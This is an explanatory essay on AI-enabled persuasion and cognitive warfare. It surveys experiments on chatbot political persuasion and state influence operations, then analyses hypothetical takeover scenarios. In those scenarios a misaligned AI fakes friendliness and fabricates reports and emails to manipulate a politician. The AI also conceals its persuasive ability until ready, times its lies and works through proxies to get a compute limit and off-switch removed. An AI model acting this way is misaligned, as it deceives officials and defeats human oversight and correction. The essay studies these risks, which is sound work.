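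Soldiers and spies are legitimate targets of deception because they have joined a contest in which each side expects the other to cheat. In 1943 British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse and let it drift ashore in Spain, and the Germans moved their defences to Greece. Skerker approves because the victims were German intelligence officers who used similar deceptions themselves. He condemns a 1968 East German operation because it lied to the public. Agents working in West German research institutes "defected" and claimed to have fled secret programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which did not exist. He makes few exceptions, but one may be a CIA operation from the 1960s that printed near-copies of East German magazines and slipped in accurate news that the authorities wanted to suppress. Skerker is inclined to allow this because the false cover helped undo a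 larger deception.

The comedies fail the second question because the mountain people had attacked nobody. The third is easier for officials to get around than it looks, because Skerker lets them rely on what appears to serve national security, except for patently unjust aims such as genocide and colonialism. The government in the capital would certainly say that keeping the country together served national security. Most of the protection therefore comes from the rule about audiences, which Miller would relax in wartime.

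Gross also notes that in conventional war, an army that respects the rules harms civilians only as a side effect, whereas in soft war civilians are often the intended targets, so the limits on side effects no longer apply. He looks for a substitute in the law of countermeasures, which allows a wronged state to do roughly equal damage in return. Trade arbitrators can measure this damage in money, although in a dispute over coffee the cost may fall on sugar growers who had nothing to do with it. It's hard to see how anyone would calculate damage equivalent to making two million people indifferent to independence.

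Methods called "non-lethal" can still lead to deaths. Skerker points out that a lie can persist and change for generations. In 1903 the Russian secret police forged the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a supposed Jewish plan for world domination, and people still cite it to justify violence against Jews. In Rwanda in the early 1990s, a radio station told Hutu listeners that the Tutsi planned to seize power and urged "defensive" massacres. The genocide of 1994 killed hundreds of thousands of people.

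### Recovery and cost

Skerker considers deception worse than robbery or assault in one respect, because a successfully deceived person believes he is acting in his own interest, while someone who has been robbed knows it and can call for help. For a whole people, the effect may be permanent. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 and regained independence in 1918, partly because a great many Poles still wanted it. If the partitioning powers had removed that desire, the collapse of their three empires would not have led to Poland's return.

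But killing is also irreversible for the person killed, whereas the mountain people are alive and can change their minds again. The historian's files might prompt some of them to do so. A change of desire is most likely to be irreversible for a shared aim, which dies out if nobody passes it on. People who count harm person by person will think that this heavily favours the comedies, but those who think that peoples and their projects matter in their own right will be less sure.

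Influence operations are also usually much cheaper than military ones and easier to deny. The expense of war deters many governments from starting one, and a cheap substitute would remove that restraint. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that AI has "alarmingly" lowered the barrier to engineering people's behaviour.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government wants to control ten regions but would go to war for only one. It fights that war, 10,000 people die, and one people loses its independence. Suppose instead that it has a covert method that costs almost nothing and works three times in ten. It tries the method on all ten regions and leaves the other seven alone when it fails. Three peoples lose their independence and nobody dies. Some would consider that a clear improvement, while others would weigh the 10,000 lives saved against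 the two additional conquests. If two of the seven failed attempts are discovered and each sets off a war as deadly as the first, 20,000 people die, and the covert method has led to more deaths as well as more conquests. Nobody knows the true figures, though the measured effects of online campaigns so far suggest a success rate well below three in ten.

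## What present AI systems can do to opinions and resolve

Past influence campaigns mostly used leaflets, broadcasts and posts, which people could ignore. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold a separate conversation with each person and answer every objection. Since 2024 researchers have tested such conversations on tens of thousands of people and found much larger effects than anyone measured for the Russian accounts on Twitter. However, the participants were mostly volunteers paid to talk to a chatbot about politics.

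### What one conversation does to stated opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and published it in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They recruited 76,977 British adults online and asked them how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. People in the treatment groups then chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised agreement by about 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. GPT-4o moved people 41% further by chatting than through a 200-word message it had written.

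Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages before the 2024 election with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved potential Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts this at roughly four times the effect of advertising in the two previous presidential elections. Before Canada's 2025 election, the share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 percentage points after they talked to a model that supported him. Support for his rival, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7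 points after people talked to a model that supported Poilievre.

The models persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 further than the canvassers. Of the people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The debaters had picked ten issues they expected to argue well, so these rates would probably be lower for a belief that people had organised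 their lives around.

### Facts, training and tailoring

The models persuaded mainly by producing many factual claims. The 2025 *Science* study compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

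This also seems to explain the models' advantage over the debaters. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours training against them. In Canada, telling the pro-Poilievre model to avoid facts cut its gain from 7 points to 2.5.

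Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that reply. A group without much money could use this method, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o.

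Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Other researchers have found larger benefits, perhaps because they tailored messages to personality and not just to demographics and stated opinions. Still, the first two results are a problem for the proposal to define cognitive warfare by its use of personal profiles, since the profiles may contribute little to the effect.

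Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use real information, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people felt their partner had lied.

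A listener who is impressed by a model's 37 claims, true or not, has not considered how many claims it could have produced for the opposite conclusion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit on persuasion does not protect such a listener, because it holds only for rational audiences.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether underhand methods work better than argument. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition they also told it to use tricks such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. A control group read cards with one-sided information instead. The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

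On public policy, the model used at least one of these tricks in 30% of its replies when instructed to, and in 9% when it was not. Both versions were generally more persuasive than the cards, but the more manipulative one persuaded no more people than the other. It was better, however, at reversing people's preferences between health supplements and at strengthening their existing preferences about investments. We can therefore learn little from a test on voters about whether manipulation would work on soldiers.

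### From agreeing to acting

Changing someone's opinion is a different task from getting them to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

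Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but most of the additional signatures came from people who had already supported it.

Most of the effect on opinions wears off, as follow-up surveys show:

| Experiment | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect later |
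|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | About 10 points | 36% to 42% of it left after one month |
| American presidential candidates | 2 to 4 points | About a third left after a month or more |
| Models compared with debaters and canvassers | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |
| Models asking for donations to Save the Children | 21 pence more of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect on a new decision after about 4.5 months |

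The human persuaders' effect on opinions had vanished by the last follow-up, so the models' 1.9 points was still the larger effect. But keeping a population's opinions changed for a year would require repeated conversations.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 registered American voters used for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it found a natural opening in the conversation. At the end, some of the users whose assistant had behaved normally had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

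The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about ten times as much as the eight-week secret campaign, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the conversation shifted answers by about 21 percentage points and the campaign by about 1. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the campaign's effect was growing over time.

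The main obstacle was that people seldom discussed anything relevant. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Even among users who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The secret arguments came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Targeted users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

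A determined government might do better. The researchers gave their assistant cautious instructions and no special training, and the users knew they were in a study. An occupier that allowed only one chatbot in a captured town also wouldn't have to worry about losing customers, as a company does. Even so, this study is the closest we have to a test of a slow, covert campaign like the twenty years of comedies in the mountain region, though viewers would have chosen to watch those. It gives little support to the idea that an AI system can quietly talk a population out of its aims.

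Campaigns that operate openly also have trouble getting people to talk to their chatbots. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods can currently reach more people.

### The distance from the will to fight

None of these experiments measured how willing people were to keep contesting a goal when doing so required sacrifice. The participants had agreed to take part, heard nobody argue the other side during the conversation and lost nothing by changing their answers. A soldier who decides his war is pointless still has to get past his officers and leave the men beside him, and the officers and men will probably argue against his leaving.

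Pollsters ask people whether they would fight for their country, and Czechs became more likely to say yes after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An experimenter could easily ask the same question before and after a conversation with a chatbot, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

The closest experiment, in Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), tested support for another country's war. In December 2024, Walter asked 811 Americans how much their government should help Ukraine, on a seven-point scale from stopping all support to doing whatever it took to win. A chatbot then spent up to six minutes trying to move participants towards the middle option, keeping support at its current level. This reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and some of the effect remained a month later.

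The comparison probably overstates the persuasive chatbot's effect, because the control chatbot had instructions to leave people more confident in the view they already held and may have hardened opinions that would otherwise have stayed the same. In a second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot did no better than human persuaders or a plain list of arguments. Also, Americans who come to favour less aid for Ukraine have not lost any will to fight, because they were not going to fight in the war themselves.

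Arguments about defence can also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot arguing for lower American military spending suggested that the money could go to border security instead. This reminded one participant of worries about immigration, and he or she ended up wanting to spend more on defence. More vivid material may not be more persuasive. *Let's Get Reel* found that AI-generated video changed people's foreign-policy preferences no more than long plain text did.

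In the American election experiment, the models persuaded supporters of the candidate they argued for to rate themselves 2 to 3 points more likely to vote on a 100-point scale, but did not measurably discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. In the petition experiments, too, the people who acted were mainly sympathisers. If this pattern holds in war, present AI systems would be better at strengthening the resolve of the side that runs them than at weakening the enemy's. Voting and signing petitions require little sacrifice, though, so this is only a guess about soldiers.

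Research on actual surrender has not involved AI. The Geopost's *Propaganda si armë lufte* describes interviews with 1,060 Russian prisoners of war. Those who believed Kremlin propaganda more strongly were less likely to have surrendered voluntarily, and almost twice as willing to fight again after captivity. The propaganda may have strengthened their resolve, but men who already supported the war would also be more likely to believe the official justifications for it and to keep fighting.

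Soldiers would presumably distrust an enemy's chatbot, but it is unclear how much this would protect them. Participants in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reported more of one kind of trust in a model when they thought it was American than when they thought it was Chinese, but attitudes changed about as much with either label. However, a Chinese label in peacetime is a much weaker warning than soldiers would get from a besieging army.

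Small effects could still matter more in a garrison than in an opinion poll, because a few departures can lead the other defenders to leave too. An attacker might not even need real departures, since many AI-run accounts posing as soldiers who were leaving could persuade the real soldiers that the position was already lost. The experiments tested one model talking to one person, so they do not show whether this would work.

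### Plans, deployments and measured effects

Published military plans go well beyond what researchers have shown to work. RAND has described proposals by Li Bicheng, a Chinese researcher with military ties, for AI systems that would run networks of false accounts and write their posts. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from DKI APCSS, a US defence department centre for Asia-Pacific security studies, cites work by Libby Lange on China's pursuit of "algorithmic cognitive warfare", which would fit content to each person's mind. American forces have similar ambitions. In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a US Special Operations Command document that listed technologies the command hoped to acquire, including groups of AI agents that would influence foreign audiences and suppress opposing arguments. The list doesn't show whether the command has such a system.

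Governments and contractors have already put AI to simpler uses. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company had used its models for tasks such as writing posts and translating articles. OpenAI found no sign that the models had greatly increased the operations' audiences. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for several clients. The operation used Claude to write comments and decide when each account should like, share or reply to other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. Both companies' reports leave out operations that used other companies' models or escaped detection.

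Some propagandists now write for chatbots as well as for people. At a forum covered by TaiwanPlus' *How Authoritarian Countries Target Democracies Like Taiwan Online*, a Ukrainian researcher said that Russia and China publish the same articles in many languages so that chatbots will repeat them in their answers. According to the same report, researchers believe GoLaxy, a Chinese company with state backing, has completely automated its production of disinformation. Euronews (2026) reports a study in which the language of a question affected how likely chatbots were to include propaganda in their answers about the war in Ukraine. Propagandists who reach people through chatbots do not have to start a conversation, because the user has already asked about the war.

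There is much less evidence of effects. *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, found that Taiwanese who got information from influencers and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns target heavily, agreed more with Chinese narratives. But people who already sympathise with China may choose those sources, and FPRI accepts that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

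In April 2026, Hungary's ruling party used AI-generated pictures and synthetic newsreaders in an election campaign that appealed to weariness with the war in Ukraine. The party lost by a landslide, and StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, concludes that the propaganda failed. However, the election result cannot show whether the party would have done worse without the propaganda.

A large audience also does not prove that anyone changed their mind. Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* summarises an essay by Renée DiResta, an American propaganda researcher, whose examples include AI-generated Iranian war videos in the style of Lego. She argues that people share such content because it is funny or strange, without necessarily agreeing with it.

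### Defences and developers' rules

The simplest defence is to tell people what a chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was trying to persuade them. A notice saying only that AI wrote a message may achieve little, but the European Union's rules mostly require this weaker kind.

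Warnings about chatbots can also make people reject the truth. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics by explaining what most academic economists think. It had less success with people who had first read that it was politically biased. A government that taught its citizens to distrust every chatbot would therefore weaken a tool it might want to use. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. They also suggest that outsiders should regularly ask popular chatbots the same questions and look for sudden political changes in the answers, since even secret persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes.

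AI developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI removed it from its main safety framework in April 2025 and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks under its own framework. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it published results from some of the tests that Akbulut and colleagues describe. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to run influence operations with Claude.

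The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques if they cause significant harm or are likely to, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Company policies also fail to prevent some military uses, because a company can block a customer who uses a model on its servers but not an army that has downloaded a free model and trained it to persuade.

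## A hypothetical AI that prevails over people by changing their will

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for whatever their operators chose. More speculative work considers an AI that has its own goals, is much better at changing minds, and uses this ability on people who stand in its way. Suppose a government limits how much computing power an AI may use and keeps a switch that can turn it off. The AI could achieve more of its goals without the limit. It might seize the data centres or threaten to black out the capital. Or it might talk to ministers, officials and voters until hardly anyone wanted the limit and parliament repealed it in an ordinary vote.

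Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, would count all three methods as military. They define war by its effect on the opponent's will and existence, and treat the hardware, casualties and suffering as by-products. They point out that a tank is only one possible instrument of war, and that people can also use one to put out fires on oil rigs. Under their definition, an AI militarizes when it creates instruments that can kill an opponent or "change his will without negotiations", and adopts strategies for winning a struggle for world domination. They list the "mass rewriting of human preferences" among these instruments.

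### What "without negotiations" leaves out

The phrase "without negotiations" is important because people change each other's wills all the time. In a negotiation, each side offers something and either can refuse. If the government accepted the AI's offer to run the country's hospitals in return for a higher limit, that would be trade. Szafranski's broad definition of warfare includes the bribed general, but the phrase excludes him because he makes a deal with the attacker.

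Threats are harder to classify, because "Lift the limit or the lights go out" is a kind of offer that the government can refuse, and so could be called negotiation. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a threat to someone's existence as the most powerful way of affecting his will, and their main example is the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They presumably mean to exclude only bargaining without threats.

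As worded, the definition includes honest persuasion. Suppose the AI publishes an accurate study showing that the limit does nothing for safety, and voters read it and change their minds. The AI has changed their will without negotiation. If "negotiation" meant any exchange in which people hear reasons and remain free to reject them, the definition would exclude the study. But it would also exclude many deceptive conversations, because the victim of a lying chatbot can answer back and say no. To separate the two, the definition would need a test for manipulation, such as whether the influence would still work if the AI disclosed what it was doing.

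Turchin and Denkenberger have a better argument for treating gentle methods as war, which is that the victims can no longer influence the future according to their own goals, so "they lose everything". They are replying to the many writers who expect the first superintelligent AI to be so far ahead of everyone that it could win by barely visible means, and who don't call this military action because nobody would notice any harm. They say something similar about an AI that uses tiny robots to disable a country's nuclear weapons. This would look peaceful from outside, but the country would regard it as an act of war.

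"Everything" is accurate for people whose goals an AI has completely rewritten. But voters who have stopped caring about a limit on computing can still pursue all their other goals, at least until the AI uses its new power against one of those goals. And an event that greatly reduces a people's influence over the future isn't necessarily a war, since a plague can do the same.

They also predict that if AI systems improve slowly, several of similar strength will exist at once, and each will have to invest more in destructive weapons and less in the "small, invasive, will-changing type". They don't explain why, but presumably an AI can predict and steer a much weaker mind more easily than an equal one. They expect a young AI, short of time, to prefer simple and brutal plans because these take less computation.

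The prediction is about what an AI would build to use against its equals. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI whose owners help it will outpace one that has to escape from them first. Closely matched rivals would then have good reason to compete for human support, so people might see more persuasion in such a world.

### The argument for winning by persuasion

The case that an AI could defeat people by changing their will rests on four premises:

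1. The AI has goals that people would contest if they understood them.
2. Influence is cheaper and safer for it than force.
3. It is enough to change the minds of a few key people, or to exploit a divided public.
4. People's defences do not keep up.

Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how persuasive the AI would have to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom required extreme persuasive skill in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, he lists social manipulation, hacking and strategic planning among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control and win support. In his scenario, it pretends to be friendly while it prepares,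 then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Manipulation gets this AI into a position to use force, so the scenario is only partly one of victory without fighting.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, argues that a much smaller advantage would be enough. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over countries with human abilities, so an AI slightly better than they were at persuasion could do the same through human proxies.

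In *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labels as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) asks whether something like an AI takeover could happen without any AI that has general intelligence or goals. People would use persuasion tools, such as software that coaches a speaker on how to win over a particular listener, and the ideologies with the best tools would spread. With no such AI, the winners would be people. Kokotajlo doubts that the effect would be drastic. He expects the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together.

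### Why an AI might prefer influence to force

Goldstein supports the first premise with the usual arguments. An AI acquires its goals in training instead of having developers write them in directly, and training rewards only an approximation of what the developers want. More power and resources also help with almost any goal, so an AI could come into conflict with people over computing power whatever its other goals were.

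An AI whose goals conflict with people's might still trade with them instead of taking over. If it wanted more computing power, it could earn money and buy it, as a company would. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents trade for as long as they gain more from trading than from taking what they want. On that reasoning, an AI that could easily talk people out of their resources would have less reason to pay for them.

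Influence does look less destructive and less risky for the AI than war. An attack on a country would destroy power stations and chip factories that the AI needs, and kill the people who run them. A failed attack also reveals the attacker, while a failed attempt to persuade a minister may not raise suspicion. The advantage is greatest before robots can do most physical work, because until then the AI needs people. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI in that position would do with the power it had gained. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, get them to build the robots, and only then take over.

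Persuasion takes time, though, and an AI with rivals may not have much. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were on course to build a superintelligent AI at random moments within a year, the second would typically appear about eight hours after the first. They admit that most existing teams aren't trying to build one, so the real gap would probably be longer. An AI that expected a competitor within days still couldn't wait several months for public opinion to shift. The one long test of covert persuasion by a chatbot lasted eight weeks and barely changed anyone's views.

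### Whom it would have to persuade

An AI would not need to win over a whole population if a few people could give it what it wanted. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests the heads of AI companies as the first targets. These executives already expect AI to turn out well, and their products reach almost a billion people and write code that runs nearly everywhere.

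The essay also suggests backing many ambitious people at once and concentrating on those who make progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 proxies independently has a 2% chance of gaining power. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if each also has a 1% independent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Backing more people raises the chances of both success and exposure, so the plan is attractive only if the AI can survive being caught, for example because the proxies don't know who is helping them.

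The essay cites users who developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots and wrecked their own lives as evidence that people are easy to manipulate. Such cases show that some people are very vulnerable. An AI looking for proxies could pick vulnerable users, but it can't choose the minister of technology, who may not be as vulnerable. The commenters also mention Charles Manson, who controlled his followers partly with drugs and power games, which a chatbot would need human help to supply.

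*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI might persuade a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI has already earned the politician's trust, partly by warning him about an infrastructure bill. He ignored the warning, and his state had to spend $40 million on repairs. Now the AI tells him that the adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away. A think-tank report criticizes the adviser's record, and voters email to demand action on an issue the adviser told him to ignore. An AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the emails. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

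One reader objected that politicians have always had advisers like this. Human experts exaggerate threats from their own field and bring their political biases to work, but their influence is not irresistible and democracies have survived it. The essay's author replied that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers, and that politicians still mostly judge for themselves whether the adviser is right. An AI could advise everyone in the government at once and summarise the documents they use to check its advice. The reader accepted that people would be tempted to defer to such capable AI systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for a problem that comes from the AI's competence.

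A minister who lifts the computing limit because a trusted AI says it is useless still wants a safe country. He might reverse the decision if he learned the truth. An AI that relied on deference would have to keep him from learning it or act before he found out.

Persuading a leader does not persuade his followers either. The dictators in the historical comparison won over enough people to gain control of the police and the army, then used those forces against everyone else. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of Hernán Cortés, whose small expedition beat the far larger Aztec Empire by allying with its discontented subject peoples and by using terror and torture. The alliances made victory possible, but Cortés still had to defeat the Aztecs in a war. An AI that took power in this way would change the will of a few people and coerce the rest.

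### Whether defences would keep up

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began as an argument with a friend who thought that society resists takeover. A hacker can take over a computer in a moment, but people notice odd events and adapt. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worries that an AI could trade shares well enough to acquire much of the world's wealth. Another answers that the world would sooner close the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper. Power that depends on rules people can change is less secure than it looks. The essay replies that revolutions do happen, especially in a crisis, and that an AI could wait for one or help to cause it.

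Evolution may have made persuasion a difficult skill to improve on. A commenter on the essay suggests that our ancestors' success in having children depended on persuading each other, so the human mind is already highly tuned for persuasion but not for mathematics. He therefore expected AI to surpass people at mathematics long before it surpassed them at persuasion. In written debates, however, AI models have already beaten expert human persuaders, largely through speed, which evolution did not prepare people for. Evolution presumably did favour people who were hard to talk out of things they badly needed. The subjects of the experiments gave up nothing by agreeing, so the results may not show whether AI could overcome that resistance.

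Rival AI systems could expose each other's lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that this would happen by default, since the second AI would have to want to expose the first and be able to. A politician who saw two trusted systems contradict each other might stop believing both, but might also side with one or dismiss the contradiction as an ordinary error. The essay recommends assigning systems with conflicting goals in advance to check each other, and denying copies of the same system a large shared memory they could use to coordinate.

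People may also become warier the more often they catch an AI lying. The essay counters that anyone who distrusts a very competent AI will work more slowly than rivals who trust it, and will lose out to them. But trusting it helps only if it rarely lies. Suppose an AI gives a minister 1,000 pieces of advice and lies in one of them. If he can't tell which, he should believe each with 99.9% confidence, and the lie succeeds because he reasons well. If it lied in 300, he would do better to ignore it. The AI therefore has to save its lies for the decisions that matter most to it, which helps the minister work out which advice to check. He can independently check any advice about the AI's own powers, however good the rest of its record is.

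That requires officials who check their information. A reader of the essay points out that British police once banned Israeli football fans from a match partly because of an earlier visit by their team that an AI had made up. Nobody was trying to deceive the police. In January 2026 the US defence secretary announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

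### When people and an AI would fight or bargain

Goldstein considers an AI that would prevail, if at all, by violence. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for a goal, and he limits his account to AI systems about as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, while much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. The bargaining model applies to systems between these extremes, and both sides would do better to settle.

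The main obstacle is that the AI's strength is likely to grow. Suppose people and an AI dispute something worth 100 a year for two years, and war would destroy a tenth of it. People would have a 0.7 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.1 next year. Whoever wins now keeps the prize for both years, so fighting now is worth 126 to people (0.7 × 90 × 2). If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the full 100 this year. Next year it could get 81 by fighting (0.9 × 90), so it would leave them no more than 19. Waiting is therefore worth at most 119 to people, so they do better to attack now, even if the AI offers them all it can.

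Persuasive ability could cause the same problem. If people expect that an AI will be able to talk them out of resisting next year, their present values give them a reason to switch it off now. An AI that could already remove their wish to resist would face no war, so it would have a reason to hide the ability until it was ready to use it.

Goldstein also fears that a war would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Human enemies limit their wars with the help of obvious boundaries, such as coastlines, and by sparing each other's civilians. An AI may have no territory, and no civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

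His remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities, letting AI systems own property so that they gain from trade, and admitting them to democratic institutions. The last remedy would make war less attractive to an AI, but would also give the AI a lawful way to campaign against the computing limit.

### Losing control without an opponent

People might also lose control without any person or AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might too. Human soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might obey. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. *Dimensional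 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

The computing limit might disappear this way. Officials raise it a little each year because a neighbouring country has done so, and hospitals and banks come to depend on the extra capacity. After twenty years nobody could enforce the old limit without shutting down the hospitals and banks.

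In Clausewitz's terms, people would mostly have lost their means. They might want control as much as ever but find that strikes and votes no longer achieved anything. But Kulveit and colleagues think culture could also change what people want. Until now, the damage from harmful ideas has been limited because they needed human hosts, and communities they ruined tended to lose out to others. AI systems could keep such ideas going without healthy hosts, and spread new ones faster than people learn to be wary of them, as they gradually did with spam.

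People might notice and use the state to protect themselves, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that if the state distributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This makes the remedy risky, but it could still work. Governments have restrained competition before, for instance by banning child labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also observes that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI.

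This process would involve no plot to expose and no enemy to bargain with or switch off. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it instead, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A hostile AI could conceal its aims amid the same trends, because each concession it obtained would look like another response to competition.

### Which of these would be warfare

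The table applies Szafranski's broad definition of warfare and Žilinčík's narrow one, which requires violence, or the resolve to use it, on both sides.

| Outcome | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| An AI secretly persuades a country to lift the limit | Warfare | Not warfare |
| An AI's human proxies seize power and others resist by force | Warfare | Warfare |
| People and an AI fight, as Goldstein fears | Warfare | Warfare |
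| They settle peacefully through trade | Not warfare, unless one side is trying to subdue the other | Not warfare |
| People gradually lose control and nobody intends it | Not warfare | Not warfare |

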